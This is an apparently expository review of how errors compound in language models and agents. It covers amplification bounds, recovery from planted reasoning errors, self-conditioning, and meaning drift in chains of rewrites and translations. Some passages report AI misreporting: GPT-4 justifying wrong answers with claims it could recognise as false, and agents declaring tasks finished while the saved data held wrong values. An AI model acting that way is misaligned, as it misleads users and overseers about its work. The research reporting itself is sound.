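The number of routes doubles with every extra step, so an error can grow even when each direct influence shrinks it. Suppose every direct influence of one step on another has a norm of 0.5, so that each halves the error it passes on. The factor from step 1 is 0.5 at step 2, 0.75 at step 3 and 1.125 at step 4, and by step 11 it is about 19. To guarantee that errors stay bounded, the direct influences on each step have to sum to less than 1. These factors are a worst case, since the formula assumes that errors arriving by different routes always reinforce each other.

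The main result compares the model's loss at the final step T when it works from its own earlier steps (L) with its loss at that step when it works from correct ones (L*).

|L − L*| ≤ C₁ Σₜ ρₜ⁽ᵀ⁾ εₜ + (C₁C₂/2) Σₜ ρₜ⁽ᵀ⁾ (Σᵢ rᵢ)²

The first term multiplies εₜ, the largest new error at each step, by the factor by which it grows or shrinks by the last step. The second term corrects for treating the model as linear near the correct path. It uses rᵢ, the largest error at an earlier step i when the model works from its own output.

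The result requires the model to be smooth, meaning that the loss changes at a rate of at most C₁ as the output changes, and the Jacobian changes at a rate of at most C₂ as the input changes. The bound is also partly circular as a forecast, because it uses the rᵢ, which are accumulated errors of the kind it is meant to explain.

A model picks one token or another, so text doesn't change smoothly. Li and colleagues therefore replace the chosen token with an average of all tokens, weighted by their probabilities. They also use the largest norm in their dataset instead of the largest over all possible inputs, so their results are estimates of the bound.

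### What the tests found

They fine-tuned three small models, Qwen-1.5B, Llama-1B and Gemma-2B, to carry out standard algorithms on ten-node graphs, in chains of one to six steps. The table shows the gap between the two losses on Bellman-Ford, a shortest-path algorithm. The gap is zero for one step because a one-step chain has no earlier output that could be wrong.

| Steps | Qwen-1.5B | Llama-1B | Gemma-2B |
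| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| 4 | 0.47 | 0.85 | 1.21 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 1.84 | 2.11 |

The gap grows faster than it would if equal errors added up. It is less clear whether the gap grows exponentially, as the paper suggests it can. Exponential growth would multiply the gap by the same factor with each added step, but the factor shrinks each time, from 6 to 2.2 for Llama and from 5.3 to 1.7 for Gemma. Four data points per model are too few to tell an exponential from a gentler curve.

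For Qwen, the bound is between six and nine times the measured gap, which is good for a worst-case result. For Gemma and Llama, it is between about 36,000 and 2.3 million times the gap. At five steps, for example, the bound for Llama is 4.3 million and the gap is 1.84. The bounds for these two models are so loose because C₂ is over 1,000 for Gemma and over 3,000 for Llama, compared with around 5 for Qwen. Their Jacobians change so sharply between nearby inputs that the straight-line approximation is of little use. The bound still ranks training methods in the right order on both models, so it may work as a relative measure.

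Li and colleagues also prove that a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, can learn a process in which errors shrink. They train a one-layer version to imitate gradient descent, which improves a guess by repeatedly moving it a little way towards a better fit to the data. For linear functions, a case adapted from earlier work, the final error is

(error of gradient descent itself) + Σᵢ Jᵀ⁻ⁱ Δᵢ,

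where Δᵢ is the fresh error at step i and T − i is the number of steps left. This is the scalar recursion with a matrix J in place of a. Training brings J close to the matrix by which gradient descent shrinks the distance to the answer, so old errors die out and longer chains give better results.

The proof shows that models which feed on their own output need not amplify errors. But the result depends largely on the task, because gradient descent, like the square-root method, moves any reasonable guess towards the answer. The version for quadratic functions also starts from a guess that points in exactly the right direction and has at least three quarters of the right length, and few real projects start that close to the answer.

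### Training a model to amplify less

If long chains fail because errors are amplified, reducing the amplification should raise accuracy even when single steps get no better. Li and colleagues tried to reduce it in two ways. They trained the model on a random sample of the intermediate steps, which shortens the chain, and they rounded its weights to a few bits during training, which makes its output less sensitive to its input.

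The paper reports that the combination cut the amplification factor 3- to 8-fold, but it also reports a reduction of only 43% for Qwen across three tasks. Accuracy rose by an average of 3.5% over seven tasks. I calculate an average gain of about 2.6 percentage points over the best competing method on each task.

The results for rounding alone are more informative, because they separate the amplification factor from single-step errors. Dijkstra's algorithm also finds shortest paths, and Prim's finds the network with the lowest total edge weight that connects every node.

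| Task | Bits per weight | Amplification factor | Sum of single-step errors | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dijkstra | 32 | 34.4 | 1.8 | 73.1% |
| Dijkstra | 1 | 9.3 | 2.9 | 76.2% |
| Prim | 32 | 69.8 | 2.3 | 62.3% |
| Prim | 1 | 11.9 | 3.0 | 66.3% |
| Bellman-Ford | 32 | 177.0 | 2.3 | 75.3% |
| Bellman-Ford | 4 | 166.7 | 1.8 | 80.3% |
| Bellman-Ford | 1 | 143.6 | 3.6 | 69.6% |

On Dijkstra and Prim, the models got worse at single steps but better at the whole task, as one would expect if amplification matters. Bellman-Ford fits less well, because the best accuracy came with an amplification factor only 6% lower than the original and with smaller single-step errors, while the lowest factor came with the worst accuracy. So amplification matters in these models, but single-step accuracy still matters too.

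The gains were also fragile. When inputs were 10% longer than in training, the method's accuracy on Dijkstra fell from 76% to 44%. At 20% longer, every method scored below 25% on the graph tasks.

### What carries over to larger models and longer work

The formula applies to any smooth model that builds on its own output, however it was trained, but the measured values probably don't hold for reasoning models. They come from models with one or two billion parameters that learned by imitating correct steps, whereas developers train reasoning models by reinforcement learning on the models' own attempts, including mistakes. Li and colleagues leave open whether such training lowers the Jacobian norms. Outsiders can't compute Jacobians for closed models, so they suggest adding noise and observing the effect.

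Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, similarly made tiny changes to the numbers that represent the prompt in a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters, then compared the resulting runs with the original. Typically, both runs first produced the same tokens, and the difference between their internal states sometimes shrank. Then one token differed and the runs diverged abruptly. Smooth exponential curves fitted this pattern poorly. A Jacobian measured before that token could therefore suggest that errors are fading when a large divergence is a few tokens away.

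Even rounding in the hardware can make two runs diverge. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) notes that tiny numerical differences can change the chosen token when the top candidates are about equally likely. But two runs that diverge can both be right, for example when they word a proof differently.

A more direct test is to plant a mistake and see whether the final answer is still correct. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) did this with nine open-weight reasoning models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They took correct reasoning that each model had written, cut it off at one of five points, inserted a disturbance such as a wrong step or an invented fact, and had the same model continue from there eight separate times. In most cases, the models recovered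 almost perfectly. The two strongest stayed above 99% accuracy even after five wrong steps, with room to reason between them. Early disturbances did more harm than late ones, and the smallest model recovered worst.

Recovery seems to depend mainly on the model that continues the work. When the researchers swapped models after a disturbance, the smallest one reached the right answer on 65% to 68% of problems, whichever model had written the beginning, while QwQ-32B did so on 97% to 99%. This is good evidence that *a* can fall as models improve.

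The models often recovered by writing something like "wait" and checking the last step, and they stopped expressing doubt within about five sentences. But a wrong step made the remaining reasoning 9% to 32% longer in eight of the models and nearly five times as long in the ninth. Rewriting the earlier reasoning in a more confident style, without changing its content, lowered accuracy more consistently than any of the planted errors.

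These results probably overstate how well models recover in general. Von Recum and colleagues used only problems that every model could already solve, and the planted errors usually conflicted with something in the problem statement. In the tax example, nothing in the system's context conflicts with the 30-day rule. The experiment also did not cover contexts full of the model's own mistakes, where self-conditioning may make further errors more likely.

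There is some evidence that errors can level off in conversations. *Drift No More?* (2025) tracks how far a model's behaviour departs from that of a reference model, turn by turn. As in the recursion with a below 1, the difference fluctuated around a stable level instead of growing steadily. That level may still be high, and the reference model can itself be wrong.

The growth in METR's time horizons also counts against steady amplification. If errors grew by 10% at every step, extending a chain from 25 steps to 250 without increasing the final error would require the new error introduced at each step to be about two billion times smaller. The horizons have grown several hundredfold since GPT-4. Human working time only roughly tracks the number of steps, but agents seem unlikely to have improved this much if most of their errors kept growing.

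### Is there a critical length for reasoning?

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Limited Reasoning Space*, take the opposite view. They propose that for any prompt there is a built-in limit on how long a model can reason usefully, and that accuracy collapses beyond it. Their model of reasoning is a noisy dynamical system, in which each step transforms the current state and adds random noise. If the noise has variance σ² and each step multiplies errors by e^λ, the accumulated variance reaches a tolerance Ψ after

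N* ≈ (1 / 2λ) · ln(1 + Ψ(e^(2λ) − 1) / σ²)

steps. This is the scalar recursion again, with variances in place of errors. The algebra is sound, but the result depends almost entirely on λ. Let the tolerance be 100 times the noise variance. If each step multiplies errors by 1.1, the critical length is about 16 steps. If errors neither grow nor shrink, it is 100. If each step multiplies errors by 0.9, the variance levels off at about five times the noise variance and there is no critical length.

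Whether an early error grows depends on whether λ is above zero, and the paper assumes it is. It calls expansion typical of complex tasks because the model "expands on ideas". But a model can add ideas without enlarging its errors, for example when it writes a proof and each new line is checked against the axioms.

The researchers judged that measuring the Jacobian would take too much computation, so they estimated λ from attention entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its attention over earlier text. To calibrate the estimate, they marked by hand the step at which the reasoning first went wrong in 100 examples, then labelled every step before it as shrinking errors and every step after it as growing them. The estimate may therefore be a useful warning that a mistake is near, but the calibration does not establish a link to error growth, because the labels assume one. The fitted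 formula also implies that errors shrink whenever entropy is below 2.94, and a worked example in the paper gives 0.8 as the normal level.

As further support, the paper reports a correlation of 0.88 between its accumulated score and how far the model's internal state is from GPT-4o's. OpenAI doesn't give outsiders access to GPT-4o's internal states, so it is unclear what this distance measures.

The evidence for the limit itself is a drop in accuracy on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level math problems. Success fell sharply beyond about 12 steps for Mistral-7B, 20 for LLaMA-3-70B and 22 for Mixtral-8x7B. Errors don't have to grow to cause a drop like this, since independent errors at a constant 11% per step would also bring success below 10% after 20 steps. All three models are old, and current agents finish tasks that take a person days, so if there is a limit, it is now much higher.

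The proposed remedy is Halo, which has the model summarise its verified progress and restart from the summary when the score gets too high. Halo beat the other methods in the paper's tests, with smaller gains for stronger models. However, these results need to be read with care because the paper's tables seem inconsistent. With LLaMA-3-8B on Omni-MATH and the same two settings, Halo scores 56.8% in one table and 49.7% in another. Ordinary step-by-step reasoning on that benchmark scores 12.5% with LLaMA-3-70B in one table and 76.8% with the closely related LLaMA-3.1-70B in another.

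Halo's success wouldn't establish a critical length in any case, because a restart can help for other reasons. In one of the paper's examples, a model counts the arrangements of the letters in "BANANA" that keep the two Ns apart. It correctly gets 40 and confirms this by a second method, then casts doubt on that answer and gives 20 instead. Stopping after the second method would have been enough to avoid the error. To show that errors expand, the researchers would have to slightly alter a step at different points in the chain and measure the effect several steps later.

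## How a model's own mistakes lead to more mistakes

A mistake can lead to more mistakes even when no later step uses its result. Developers first train a language model to predict how text is likely to continue, and a worksheet full of wrong answers is most likely to continue with more wrong answers. This is the idea behind self-conditioning, in which a model errs more often because its context contains its own earlier errors.

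Self-conditioning is different from inheriting an error. An error in a running total carries into every later total, even if the model adds perfectly from then on. Self-conditioning would also make the model add less accurately. In the equation new error = a × old error + ε, the first term is the inherited error, and self-conditioning increases ε.

Self-conditioning begins only after a model's first mistake, so it doesn't change the chance of a perfect run. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of a mistake at each step until it makes one, and a 5% chance at each step afterwards. Over 100 steps, its chance of making no mistakes is 37%, the same as if the rate had stayed at 1%, but its average number of mistakes is about 2.5 instead of 1. The effect therefore matters most in work that can succeed despite a few mistakes, or where the system is supposed to repair them.

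### Exposure bias and snowballing

Researchers have long known of a related problem called exposure bias. A model trained only on correct earlier words gets no practice in continuing after its own mistakes, much like the learner driver in behaviour cloning. In 2015, Marc'Aurelio Ranzato and colleagues proposed reducing exposure bias with reinforcement learning. Sinha and colleagues note that the same intuition, training a model to correct its mistakes, guides more recent work on self-correction.

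Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, found that ChatGPT and GPT-4 made false claims to support earlier false claims. They asked the models yes-or-no questions, such as whether 9677 is prime. Both models nearly always began with "yes" or "no" and justified it afterwards. GPT-4 answered that 9677 is not prime because it equals 13 × 745, but 9677 is prime and 13 × 745 is 9685. When the researchers asked about the supporting claims in a separate conversation, ChatGPT recognised 67% of its own false claims as false, and GPT-4 recognised 87%.

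The models could reject most of the false claims they had used to support wrong answers when they saw those claims without the answers. Lack of knowledge therefore can't explain most of these claims. Asking the models to reason before answering removed most of the wrong answers. GPT-4 still supported about 95% of its remaining wrong answers with claims it could recognise as false when asked about them separately.

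### A running total with the plan supplied

A model can fail at a long task because it plans badly or because it carries out a good plan badly. Sinha and colleagues designed a task that tests only how well a model carries out a plan. They give the model a dictionary that maps many common five-letter words to whole numbers between −99 and 99. On each turn, the user sends one word, and the model looks up its number, adds it to the running total and replies with the new total. The model needs no knowledge beyond the dictionary and doesn't have to plan, because the user's words determine each step.

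They tested Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma3 models with 4 to 27 billion, without letting them write out their reasoning. All but the smallest model in each family were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. A model with a constant error rate would have to make mistakes on at least 4.5% of turns to do that badly. Larger models lasted longer, and the gains did not appear to shrink as size increased.

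The error rate also rose during the run, although inherited errors did not affect the score. A turn counted as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong.

The decline could have come from the growing length of the context or from the mistakes in it. To separate the two, the researchers wrote the model's earlier replies themselves, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. If all the earlier replies are correct, any decline since the first turn comes from length. Any further decline as the share of wrong replies rises comes from the errors, because the number of turns is the same.

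Both effects appeared, but the first nearly disappeared in very large models. Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, all with more than 200 billion parameters, were almost perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history. Their accuracy still fell as the share of errors in the history rose. The paper suggests that this drop comes from in-context learning, the ability to pick up a pattern from examples in the context. Larger models are better at this, and the pattern they pick up can be one of getting sums wrong.

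This is good evidence that self-conditioning exists in models without reasoning, but it doesn't explain why Qwen3-32B so rarely got through 15 turns without a mistake. The history contains no errors until the first mistake, so that mistake must come from the model's initial error rate and the growing context.

To reduce these errors, the researchers told the models to check their earlier total on every turn. Gemma3 improved at first but ran out of context sooner because the checks took up space. Showing the model only the last few turns worked better. That suits this task because the model needs only the latest total, but an agent that could see only its last few actions would lose much of its work.

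### Why reasoning models did better

Qwen3 models with thinking enabled, which reason at length before each reply, did not self-condition. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier total was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. Reinforcement learning may train a model toward the right answer instead of the most likely continuation. Or earlier turns may influence these models less because the system removes their old reasoning from the context, so they work through each turn afresh.

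The models' reasoning did not refer to their earlier answers, so they seem to have ignored the bad history rather than corrected it. They could do this because the user's messages still contained every word needed to recalculate the total. This isn't possible in much real work, since an agent can't rewrite a whole program each time it adds a function.

*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) gives an example of a model that does rely on its last answer. Qwen3-8B, with thinking turned off, numbered the records in a 400-step ledger and made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. Serval then raised one number in the model's history by 10. In all 20 runs, the count was still exactly 10 too high 16 to 20 steps later. The error persisted without growing, as in the recursion with *a* equal to 1. When a reminder of the true count came before every later message, the model returned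 to the right number within two steps.

Reasoning also greatly increased how much a model could do in one turn. Sinha and colleagues sent many words at once and looked for the longest list that a model could add up with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2 could not get past six words. With it, GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. These figures are from 2025, and all of these companies, except possibly the smaller laboratories, have since released stronger models.

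Newer models have improved less on a different test from Philippe Laban and colleagues, which splits the information for a task across several messages. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, the drop in accuracy compared with giving all the information in one message shrank only from 39% to 33% for models from GPT-5 onward. This test doesn't isolate the effect of a model's own mistakes, because the model also has to work from incomplete instructions.

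### Does the effect get worse with size?

Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, argues that larger models "snowball mistakes faster". In long factual answers from the smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, a claim was 1.08 times as likely to be unsupported when it followed an unsupported claim. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the factor was 1.71.

However, the larger model was more reliable after both supported and unsupported claims, even though a mistake raised its error rate by a larger factor. After a supported claim, its next claim was unsupported 29% of the time, compared with 74% for the small model. Multiplying these rates by the two factors gives the rates after an unsupported claim, which were about 50% for the large model and about 80% for the small one.

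Some of that difference may come from gaps in the model's knowledge rather than self-conditioning. A model that knows little about a person's childhood will probably get several claims about it wrong in a row, whether or not the first mistake affects the rest. Chakrabarti repeats the comparison using only answers that contain both supported and unsupported claims, but this doesn't account for the model knowing more about some parts of an answer than others.

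### Mistakes planted in a chain of reasoning

In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that reasoning models recovered from planted errors much less well than similar models did for von Recum and colleagues. They started the model's reasoning with empty rambling, work on an unrelated question, work on a slightly altered question, or a flawed attempt at the right question, then let the model continue.

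Accuracy fell with all four kinds of unhelpful text, by as much as 92% of its original level. When asked to judge the texts, most models could identify the first three kinds as unhelpful but struggled with flawed attempts. Larger models were worse at recovering from a short piece of unrelated work, with the smallest scoring 1.3 times as high as the largest.

The researchers read 30 failures of the 70-billion-parameter model after such an unrelated opening. In 29 of them, the model reconsidered its work at least once, but it checked details and never detected that it was solving the wrong problem. A careful review of the tax analysis could fail in the same way if it checked the price comparison but not whether the customers on the list had left.

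The two studies probably disagree because they planted different things. Von Recum and colleagues left the model's own correct work in place before the disturbance. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, the planted text was all the reasoning the model had so far, and it was often a complete solution with a final answer. So these models seem good at catching a wrong step that conflicts with the correct work around it, but much worse at abandoning a coherent line of reasoning that was wrong from the start. This explanation fits *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025), in which accuracy dropped substantially when the first reasoning step stated a slightly altered, wrong conclusion.

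The difficulty of the task also affects how often a mistake leads to a wrong answer. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took reasoning that had led to a correct answer, altered one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. The table shows how often the final answer was then wrong on school maths problems (GSM8K), exam questions from many subjects (MMLU) and a set of harder reasoning tasks (BIG-Bench Hard).

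| Model | School maths | Exam questions | Harder reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 5.1% | 2.7% | 16.8% |

On school maths, Gemma usually reached the right answer without mentioning the altered step. It could apparently find the answer without relying on what it had written, so the error did little harm. But when the researchers changed a number in a harder, multi-step arithmetic problem, the final answer was wrong 64.5% of the time. Models may therefore be worst at recovering from errors on work near the limit of their ability, where people most need them to recover.

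The reported rates of following an error on harder reasoning tasks are probably too high. In a random sample of Gemma's continuations on those tasks, human raters found that 24% followed the error, compared with 44% under the study's automatic labels. Even 24% was higher than the rate on the easier sets. DeepSeek, the only one of the three models trained for reasoning, did much better, but the researchers altered steps that came after its main reasoning, which may already have contained the right answer.

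### Why models miss their own errors

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested whether models miss errors because they can't recognise them. It gave 14 models without reasoning training the same wrong answer either in the user's message or at the beginning of the model's own reply. The models corrected the error far less often when it was in their own reply. This "blind spot" averaged 64.5%, measured as a relative drop, so a model that corrected 60% of errors in the user's message would correct only about 21% of the same errors in its own reply.

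Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. The study traces the problem to training examples, which rarely show anyone making a mistake and then correcting it. In five datasets for ordinary chat models, the typical example contained no words such as "wait" or "hold on". In two large datasets for reasoning models, the typical example contained 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. Training on 5,306 examples of corrected errors reduced the blind spot by 76%. This supports the view that self-conditioning depends on training and need not affect every system that writes one token at a time.

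But models catch planted errors more easily than natural ones. Tsui took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and showed them to the models as the user's. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them, so most would have survived even without the blind spot. The models may not have known enough to recognise them.

Reasoning models have a similar problem with natural mistakes. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) reports that on tasks requiring step-by-step work, reasoning models recovered from detected failures two to three times as often as ordinary models, but that was still only 23% of the time on a set of visual puzzles. On a logic test, the ordinary models recovered more often. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) had four AI models grade the reasoning of three newer open models on problems from AIME 2026, a difficult school maths competition. The most common self-monitoring failure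 was reasoning at length from a false premise without ever correcting it, and the graders rated almost all such cases fatal to the solution.

### When an agent's history contains failures

An agent's context fills with failed commands and error messages as well as wrong answers. Sinha and colleagues judged that between 20% and 48% of annotated failures on three agent benchmarks resembled self-conditioning, such as an agent repeating an unsuccessful search. They acknowledge that these judgements are subjective.

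*The Cost of Failure* (2026) reports a more controlled test. The researchers paused agents partway through a task and added either one to three failed actions or the same amount of neutral text to the history, without changing the environment. Both lowered success, but the failed actions lowered it by 1.9 to 3.8 percentage points more. This difference is much smaller than one might expect from the running-total experiment, where a large share of the history could be wrong.

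Recovering from one error may help an agent recover from later ones. *When to Intervene?* (2026) studied agents that made several errors in one task. After recovering from one error, they recovered from 76% of later errors of the same type and 47.5% of errors of other types. The paper suggests that agents reuse what worked the first time. Another possible explanation is that some types of error are easier to fix, so agents fix them both times. Agents that recovered from only some of their errors did no better than those that recovered from none. They finished 18% and 20.6% of tasks respectively, compared with 60% when they recovered from every error.

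Removing a mistake from an agent's history can lead to more mistakes if the error itself remains in the agent's work. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with tasks in which an agent had saved a wrong value, such as the wrong venue in a weekly plan, before GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 took over. When the researchers rewrote the history to show that the agent had saved the correct value, but left the wrong value in place, the new model got 44% of the next few entries right, compared with 50% with the unedited history. The rewritten history gave the model no reason to look for the error. Adding a note that pointed out the mistake and gave the correct value raised the share to 66%, compared with 51% for an empty note of the same length.

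The researchers created that mismatch on purpose, but similar ones arise without any editing. Agents declared 1,074 of the original runs finished. In 393 of these, the saved data contained a wrong value that the agent's history recorded as successfully set.

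## How meaning changes when text is rewritten or passed between models

In a chain of rewrites, a model receives a text with an instruction such as "rephrase this", and the next call receives only the new version and the same instruction. Later calls therefore can't check the text against the original, whereas an agent that inherits a mistake can often find it by going back to the saved files or the user's request. In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) name the rewriting process after the Markov chains of probability theory, in which the next state depends only on the current one.

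Meaning also changes when a press office has a model summarise a study, a news site has another model rewrite the summary, and a reader asks a chatbot for the main point. Repeatedly editing a document has a similar effect. So does training each new model on text generated by the previous one, although training changes the model itself.

### Why lost information stays lost

*Same Change, Different Meaning* (2026), a study of AI editing, gives the example of an editor that changes "roughly 1.5 percent water" to "exactly 1.5 percent". A true value of 1.49% fits the first phrase but not the second. Looking for a situation that the source allows but the rewrite rules out can therefore reveal a change in meaning, even when the truth is unknown. The reverse search, for a situation that the rewrite allows but the source rules out, would find lost detail.

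Suppose one report has "roughly 1.5 percent", another has "exactly 1.5 percent", and a model shortens both to "1.5 percent". The next model receives the same text for both. It can only guess whether to add "roughly" back, and it has no basis for guessing differently for the two reports. *KVMem* (2026) applies this argument to an agent's summary of its own history. If two different histories produce the same summary, an agent that has only the summary can't answer any later question that depends on the difference.

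Geng and colleagues prove a general version. Let X and Y be the probability distributions over texts for two different starting points, and let P be the rewriting step. Then

D(XP ‖ YP) ≤ D(X ‖ Y),

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how easily one can tell two distributions apart. Rewriting can preserve the difference or shrink it, but it never restores it.

Suppose that each time a model rewrites a sentence, it has a 20% chance of dropping an existing hedge and a 5% chance of adding one where there was none. After ten rewrites, a sentence that began with a hedge has about a 25% chance of having one, and a sentence that began without a hedge has about a 19% chance. A reader of the final version can therefore learn almost nothing about whether the original was hedged. With more rewrites, both figures approach 20%, which depends only on the model's rates of dropping and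 adding hedges.

The theorem doesn't determine how quickly this loss happens. Replacing "begin" with "start" may lose nothing, and the limit doesn't apply to a model that can consult the original.

### Translation and paraphrasing chains

Mohamed and colleagues measured how quickly meaning changes over chains of 100 rounds. In each round, a model translated an English text of 100 to 200 words into another language and back. The texts came from book summaries, film scripts and news articles, and the main models were Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. To score each version, they split it into small factual claims and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet check them against the original. This method detects invented and altered facts but not omissions.

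The models lost little accuracy when the other language was French, German or Dutch, and lost accuracy fastest when it was Thai. On news articles, Llama lost accuracy four to five times as fast through Thai as through French. The researchers suggest that this is because the models were trained on less Thai.

Chains through several languages did much worse. When each round passed through both French and Thai, with a randomly chosen model for each translation, only 6% of the claims matched the original after ten rounds, and 4% after 100. Adding German and Chinese increased the loss per round, but each round then contained five translations instead of three. Over the first ten rounds, each translation removed about 6% of the remaining accuracy, compared with 9% without the added languages. The extra languages seem to have done harm mainly by adding more translations.

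Mixing models had no consistent effect. In chains through French, a mixture of Llama and Mistral did worse than either model alone, but in chains through Thai its result fell between theirs. Adding a third model, Gemma-2-9B, slowed the loss in the multilingual chains. In a separate test, in which models rephrased 30 news articles in English, the three-model mixture lost meaning fastest.

The model's temperature, which controls how randomly it picks among the likely next tokens, mattered more. At a temperature of 1, Llama's translations through French kept moving further from the original. Near zero, factual accuracy fell for two rounds and then held steady. Stricter instructions not to add, omit or modify any details also preserved more facts. The near-zero result looks more like an error that levels off than one that keeps accumulating, although Mohamed and colleagues call distortion unavoidable.

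### When rewriting settles into a loop

In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had eight models, including GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, paraphrase English sentences 15 times in a row. The models tended to fall into a two-step loop, in which each version resembled the one from two rounds earlier. For example, GPT-4o-mini called the filibuster a "safeguard", then a "protection", then a "safeguard" again. Switching between models or prompts did not break the loop.

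If B is a good paraphrase of A, then A is also a good paraphrase of B, so repeated paraphrasing can easily return to earlier wording. The models also assigned higher probabilities to their choices as the rounds went on, which made new wording less likely.

For most models, similarity to the original dropped after the first paraphrase and changed little afterwards. But Wang and colleagues measured similarity by comparing embeddings, numerical representations of a text's overall meaning, and these can miss a changed claim. In the paper's sample text about Australia, goods "made right here on our shores" became "available right here" after one paraphrase, and "the best country in the world" had become "one of the most remarkable places in the world" by the fifth. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found that automated similarity measures explained less than 2% of the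 variation in human ratings of fidelity, although the models in that study were answering questions, not rewriting text.

Geng and colleagues also found loops under greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely token. Asked to rephrase "We begin with a prologue", Qwen2.5-7B alternated between "begin" and "start". With random sampling, Llama-3.1-8B expanded the same five-word sentence to 36 words over 50 rounds, adding claims that the prologue offers "essential background information" and lays "a solid foundation" for later events. When GPT-4o-mini rephrased other sentences over 500 rounds with random sampling, 66% to 76% of the chains of rewrites were still producing new sentences in the last 50 rounds.

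### Why the studies disagree

Mohamed and colleagues concluded that distortion accumulates, whereas Wang and colleagues found that similarity mostly holds after the first round. Geng and colleagues found that a text can loop or keep changing. Much of this disagreement comes from how the studies were designed.

| Study | Task | Choice of wording | Main measure | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
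| Mohamed and colleagues | Translation and rephrasing, 100 rounds | Mostly random sampling | Claims that match the original | Falls, but levels off near zero temperature |
| Wang and colleagues | Mainly paraphrasing, 15 rounds | Likeliest of ten candidates | Overall similarity | Drops once, then mostly holds |
| Geng and colleagues | Rephrasing and translation, up to 500 rounds | Greedy and random | Number of distinct sentences | Loops if greedy, often keeps changing if random |

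All three found that chains tend to settle when the model uses its most likely wording. Under random sampling, Wang and colleagues still found loops, while most of Geng and colleagues' long chains kept producing new sentences. The difference is partly due to how they measure repetition. Geng and colleagues count a sentence as new even if the only change is from "mix" to "mixture", whereas Wang and colleagues' measure treats the two sentences as nearly identical.

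The choice of measure also affects whether a settled chain appears accurate. A model can alternate indefinitely between two wrong sentences, and neither a count of distinct sentences nor a similarity score would show that they are wrong.

Checking the facts directly is better, but the result depends on which model does the checking. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026), two models looked for material changes of fact in rewritten complaints. Claude Opus 5.5 flagged 3.3% of the rewrites and GPT-5.2 flagged 11.7%, but only 1.8% were flagged by both. If every rewrite carried the same independent risk, ten in a row would alter a fact in about 28% of texts at Claude's rate and 71% at GPT-5.2's.

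### How rewriting makes claims sound more certain

Reducing randomness removes accidental changes, but it can reinforce a model's habits. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies one such habit, making claims sound more certain. In one example, a radiology report lists a chronic lung disease as one possible explanation for an X-ray finding, and a paraphrase by Qwen3-8B gives it as the cause.

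In one study, five models rewrote sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports, and GPT-5.4-mini judged which version sounded more certain. Its judgements were closer to the average human rating than a typical individual rater's were, though the human raters often disagreed. The models changed the level of certainty in 38% to 64% of the scientific paraphrases and 24% to 38% of the medical ones. Most models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it.

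Repeated paraphrasing had little further effect on scientific sentences, but it made a growing share of medical sentences sound more certain. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of the medical sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five. If every paraphrase had carried the same 20% risk, the total would have reached 67%, so later paraphrases had less effect than the first. The share of sentences that had become less certain stayed roughly flat.

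Greedy decoding made the problem worse, the opposite of what Mohamed and colleagues found for facts. This is probably because greedy decoding always omits "possibly" when the model's most likely wording does, while random sampling sometimes keeps it. Telling the models to preserve certainty roughly balanced the increases and decreases in certainty, but about 40% of the scientific paraphrases still changed it.

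Opinions can shift in a similar way. In *Stance Drift*, Liu, Bien and colleagues (2026) had one model write an argument for a given position and another infer the position from the argument. When the inferred position differed from the original, it had usually become more extreme, moved away from neutral or reversed.

### Drift within a single text

A model can also drift without rewriting anything. In 2024, Spataru and colleagues found that models writing biographies tended to give correct facts first and wrong ones later. They had Llama 2 70B write biographies of 500 people, then found the point in each one that best separated correct facts from wrong ones. Their drift score averages the share of correct facts before that point and the share of wrong facts after it.

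The average score was 0.78, while the researchers expected about 0.5 if the facts were in no particular order. This comparison overstates the difference, because choosing the best dividing point raises the score even for a random order. But a test with shuffled facts still found a significant pattern in more than 40% of the biographies.

Larger Llama 2 models got more facts right but drifted just as much. Stopping at the point that divides correct facts from wrong ones would have raised accuracy from 45% to 82%, but cut the average biography from 44 facts to 10. Finding that point also requires knowing which facts are wrong. The pattern does not show that early errors caused later ones, because biographies usually open with the best-known facts about a person, which a model is most likely to know.

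### When an agent summarises its own history

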